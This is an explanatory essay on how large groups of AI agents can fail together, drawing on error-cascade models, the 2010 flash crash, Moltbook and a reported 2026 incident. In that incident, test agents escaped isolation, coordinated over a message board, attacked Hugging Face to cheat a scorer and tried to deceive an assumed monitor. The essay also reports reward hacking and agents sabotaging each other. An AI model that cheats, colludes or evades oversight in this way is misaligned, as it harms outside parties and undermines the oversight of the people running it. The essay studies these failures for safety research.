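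To see why independence matters, suppose all agents find the same 4% of false claims convincing and reject the rest. A researcher who tested one agent on many claims would still measure a probability of 0.04. But 96% of the claims would not spread, and every agent that received one of the others would believe it. In a connected population of 10,000, the average total would be about 400 instead of 5.

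Agents may also wait to see what several others do before they act. The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave an example in 1978. In a crowd of 100, one person will riot unprompted, another will join after seeing one rioter, a third after seeing two, and so on, until all 100 are rioting. If the person who needed to see one rioter now needs to see two, the first rioter remains alone. The two crowds are almost identical on average, so measuring the average member wouldn't reveal whether the whole crowd will riot.

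### The flash crash

The best-documented sudden collective failure of older trading algorithms is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, which American regulators reconstructed from detailed trading records. That afternoon, an investment fund used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program tried to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

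High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell very quickly, bought many of these contracts and resold them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the market's volume, and the fund's program responded by selling faster.

A loop like this has a threshold too. Suppose each contract the fund sells leads to nine more trades among the other programs within a minute. Volume then rises by ten, and the fund's program sells 0.9 contracts in response, so the effect fades. If each sale leads to twelve more trades, the program sells 1.17 contracts, and its sales keep growing.

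At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was about 9% below the previous day's close. An automatic five-second pause on the futures exchange halted the slide there, and prices began to recover. The economist Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues later found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. This fits the idea that a group can fail abruptly without its members changing how they behave.

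The cause of the crash is still disputed, despite unusually good records. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a trader in London with contributing to it by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. The crash is an imperfect comparison for language-model agents because trading programs reacted mainly to prices and orders. Language-model agents can mislead each other in many more ways, but they can also notice that something is wrong and ask a person.

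### A network of weaker systems

Large groups might also gain abilities that their members lack. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any task people routinely do, could first emerge from a network of agents, none of which is generally intelligent. Developers usually imagine AGI first appearing as a single very capable model.

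The argument is partly economic. The most capable model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper, specialised agents. Common communication standards let these agents find and hire each other. For example, an agent asked for a financial report could hire others to do parts of it. As more agents with different skills join, the network can handle more kinds of task.

This could happen gradually, or suddenly if someone introduces a better way to divide up work. No developer would have built the resulting system, and safety tests of individual models would not detect it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest watching for groups that regularly solve problems none of their members can solve alone.

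So far, the evidence that groups gain such abilities is mixed. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects. Using Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens. Agents that worked independently, each on an assigned part of the code, found 21 with 6.5 million tokens. The group found about three times as many per token, but roughly half of its flaws were outside the parts assigned to the independent agents. Within those parts, the two methods were about equally efficient. They had only 12 flaws in common, so the group helped find different flaws, though it wasn't clearly better at searching the same code.

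In another Anthropic experiment, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also had private facts that together showed the other option was better. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups of other models. A single agent that had all the facts was almost always right. A network of agents may therefore fail to solve a problem even when its members together know enough to solve it, although the Mythos 5 result suggests that this happens less as models improve.

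Better models also weaken the economic argument, because there is less need to hire other models when one can do the whole job. The teams of agents that Kim and colleagues tested showed a large gain only in financial analysis.

Tomašev and colleagues want agents to deal with each other in a controlled market. Each agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner. Before taking on a risky task, it would deposit money, which it would lose if an overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Small charges on messages would discourage spam, and circuit breakers would slow or stop trading when activity looked dangerous. Safety standards for individual agents, constant monitoring, and laws and insurance would add further protection.

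In the cascade model, charges could work by reducing the number of contacts. If each agent cut its contacts from 30 to 24, each error would lead to 0.96 further errors on average, down from 1.2.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge several problems. A market is useful only if its agents can affect the outside world, but every connection to it could let harm through. Safety checks take time and money, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones unless customers will pay more for certified safety. And if a central authority can freeze any agent, powerful people or the agents themselves may try to take control of that authority.

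A more basic objection is that the rules cover only what agents do inside the market. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) treats how open the boundary is between the market and the existing economy as the critical design choice. If the boundary is completely open and nobody designed the market, the agents are just taking part in the existing economy. The safeguards would work only if someone kept agents from dealing with each other outside the market.

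### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Agents write posts, comment and vote in topic-based forums, and people can watch. Its homepage soon listed more than 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). If those counts are roughly right, well over a million of the registered agents had never written a post.

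*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and reports that the agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular forums and enforced them on others. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes, a more unequal distribution than in human social and economic systems.

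It is unclear how much of this the agents did on their own initiative. An agent joins Moltbook with a software key, and linking the agent to a human operator is optional. The key shows that a program submitted a post, but not who thought of it. An owner could write the post or tell the agent to say something that would attract attention. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) states that no human users take part in the interactions, but *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a report by the security company Wiz that calls Moltbook a social network "Any Human Can Control".

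Other researchers are more cautious. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) says only that the agents "may operate autonomously", and *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) asks whether their posting is social interaction or only a performance of it.

If many owners told their Moltbook agents to win upvotes, a strong response to upvotes may reflect the owners more than the agents. Agents may also write similar posts without influencing each other. When Anthropic asked agents to write short stories on any subject, several in separate runs chose the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission". To measure influence on Moltbook, researchers could hide votes and comments from a random sample of agents and see whether their posts still became more like everyone else's.

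### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents harmed Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. It intended each agent to work alone, without free access to the internet. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

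They were trying to pass the test by cheating. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the automatic scorer worked.

Single agents had cheated before. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes an agent that had to recreate a program during training, found a way to copy the hidden original, and received a reward for doing so. The July test also unintentionally encouraged cheating. Its 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, and some of these were probably impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, 93% came from this group. An agent working alone on such a task might well have looked for a way to cheat too.

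The message board let agents do more than they could have done alone. Some ran experiments that risked ruining their own results so that others could learn from them. A lone agent would have had little use for what it learned, since its own attempt would have failed. The agents also divided up the work, with one sending about 10% of all assignments during its active periods. METR thinks that even a long-running agent of similar ability, working alone, probably couldn't have reached some of the group's milestones. But it says this is hard to know without more experiments, and that some of the coordination may have been a distraction.

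Many agents also joined to help their peers, even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task. After one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, participation among agents on the board rose rapidly from about 20% to over 90%. This looks like the crowds Granovetter described, but the attack had also become more promising, so the agents might have joined even if they hadn't seen others join.

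The agents on the board were not typical either. Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so we can't use the 90% figure to estimate how many ordinary agents would have joined.

A message board also lowers the threshold for a cascade, because one post can reach every reader. With 1,200 readers, each needs only a 1/1,200 (about 0.0008) probability of believing a false claim for each error to cause one more on average. The July agents shared a false belief that the scorer would read the records of their work to check for cheating, and they spent much of their effort deceiving it. As METR understands it, OpenAI had set up no such check. However, the belief came from a research paper about the test, so many agents could have reached it independently.

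The incident was real, but the agents were being tested without the usual safeguards. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make agents over 100 times less likely to break into systems outside their task. All the agents in the incident worked for one company, and about 95% were copies of the same model, so it provides little evidence about agents that work for different people or organizations.

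Anderson reports that the UK AI Security Institute also found copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinating across separate test runs. He and OpenAI suspect that training models to work with other agents contributed to the July incident. If so, training agents to cooperate usefully in a coding team may also make them more willing to join groups they should avoid.

Researchers could separate the effect of the group from the behaviour of its members by testing the same model on the same tasks alone, with a message board, and with a board full of prepared messages. They could then repeat the test with 10, 100 and 1,000 agents. METR couldn't do this with the model mainly responsible because OpenAI had deactivated it.

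### Checking simulations against deployment

There is little evidence that simulations predict what large groups of agents do in real use, though some experiments reproduce a kind of behaviour that developers have seen in practice. Anthropic based one such experiment on an incident among deployed agents. It told three agents to translate the same program into three different languages, without telling them about each other, and they began to sabotage each other's work. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the oldest models ended by force or never settled. The experiment shows that such conflicts can happen and that models differ in how they end them, but it doesn't measure how often they occur among deployed agents.

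Simulations may also miss the most dangerous cases. Anderson describes a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, who found that harmful ideas spreading between agents were easy to control. He suggests this may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate realistic spread, since the researchers had to choose the ideas in advance, whereas in a real group the ideas that spread are those that happen to be good at spreading.

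Anthropic expects deployed agents to behave less alike than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and come from different companies. These differences could make them less likely to fail all at once, but could also lead to more of the misunderstandings that occurred when Hayler and colleagues paired different models.

To check a simulation properly, researchers would first use it to forecast, for example, how many agents in a real network will repeat a false claim, and publish the forecast before looking at the network's records. They would also need to forecast results for groups of different sizes, since a simulation might be accurate for ten agents and wrong for a thousand.

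Near a threshold, the measurements have to be very precise. Suppose researchers expose agents to a false claim 500 times and 20 of them pass it on. The estimated probability is 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.023 to 0.057. If each agent has 20 contacts, each error could cause between 0.46 and 1.14 more on average. That range includes 1, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the claim would die out or spread without limit. With 5,000 exposures and the same rate, the range would narrow to 0.69–0.91, and the claim would die out if the model's other assumptions hold.

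The records would have to show which model each agent used, what its owner had told it to do, and which messages it had read. Public posts like those on Moltbook contain little of this information. METR had far better data, including about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. But it had to rely on other AI agents to read most of them, and those agents made mistakes. These problems weaken the hope of Tomašev and colleagues that agents' interactions will be easier to oversee than the inner workings of a single model.

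Another obstacle is getting access to companies' records. Regulators had the authority to demand trading records after the flash crash, but METR depended on an invitation from OpenAI, which chose the dates METR could investigate and could remove non-public information from its report. The test environments that the 2026 funding call is meant to pay for could improve simulations, but researchers will still need companies' records to find out whether the results hold outside simulations.

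Companies could also look for warning signs before a large failure. In the cascade model, if an error reaches T agents on average, each error causes an average of 1 − 1/T more, which is 0.8 when T is 5 and 0.9 when T is 10. If T rose from 5 to 10, a company would know that its agents had moved halfway from 0.8 to the threshold of 1, even if no single error had yet done much damage.
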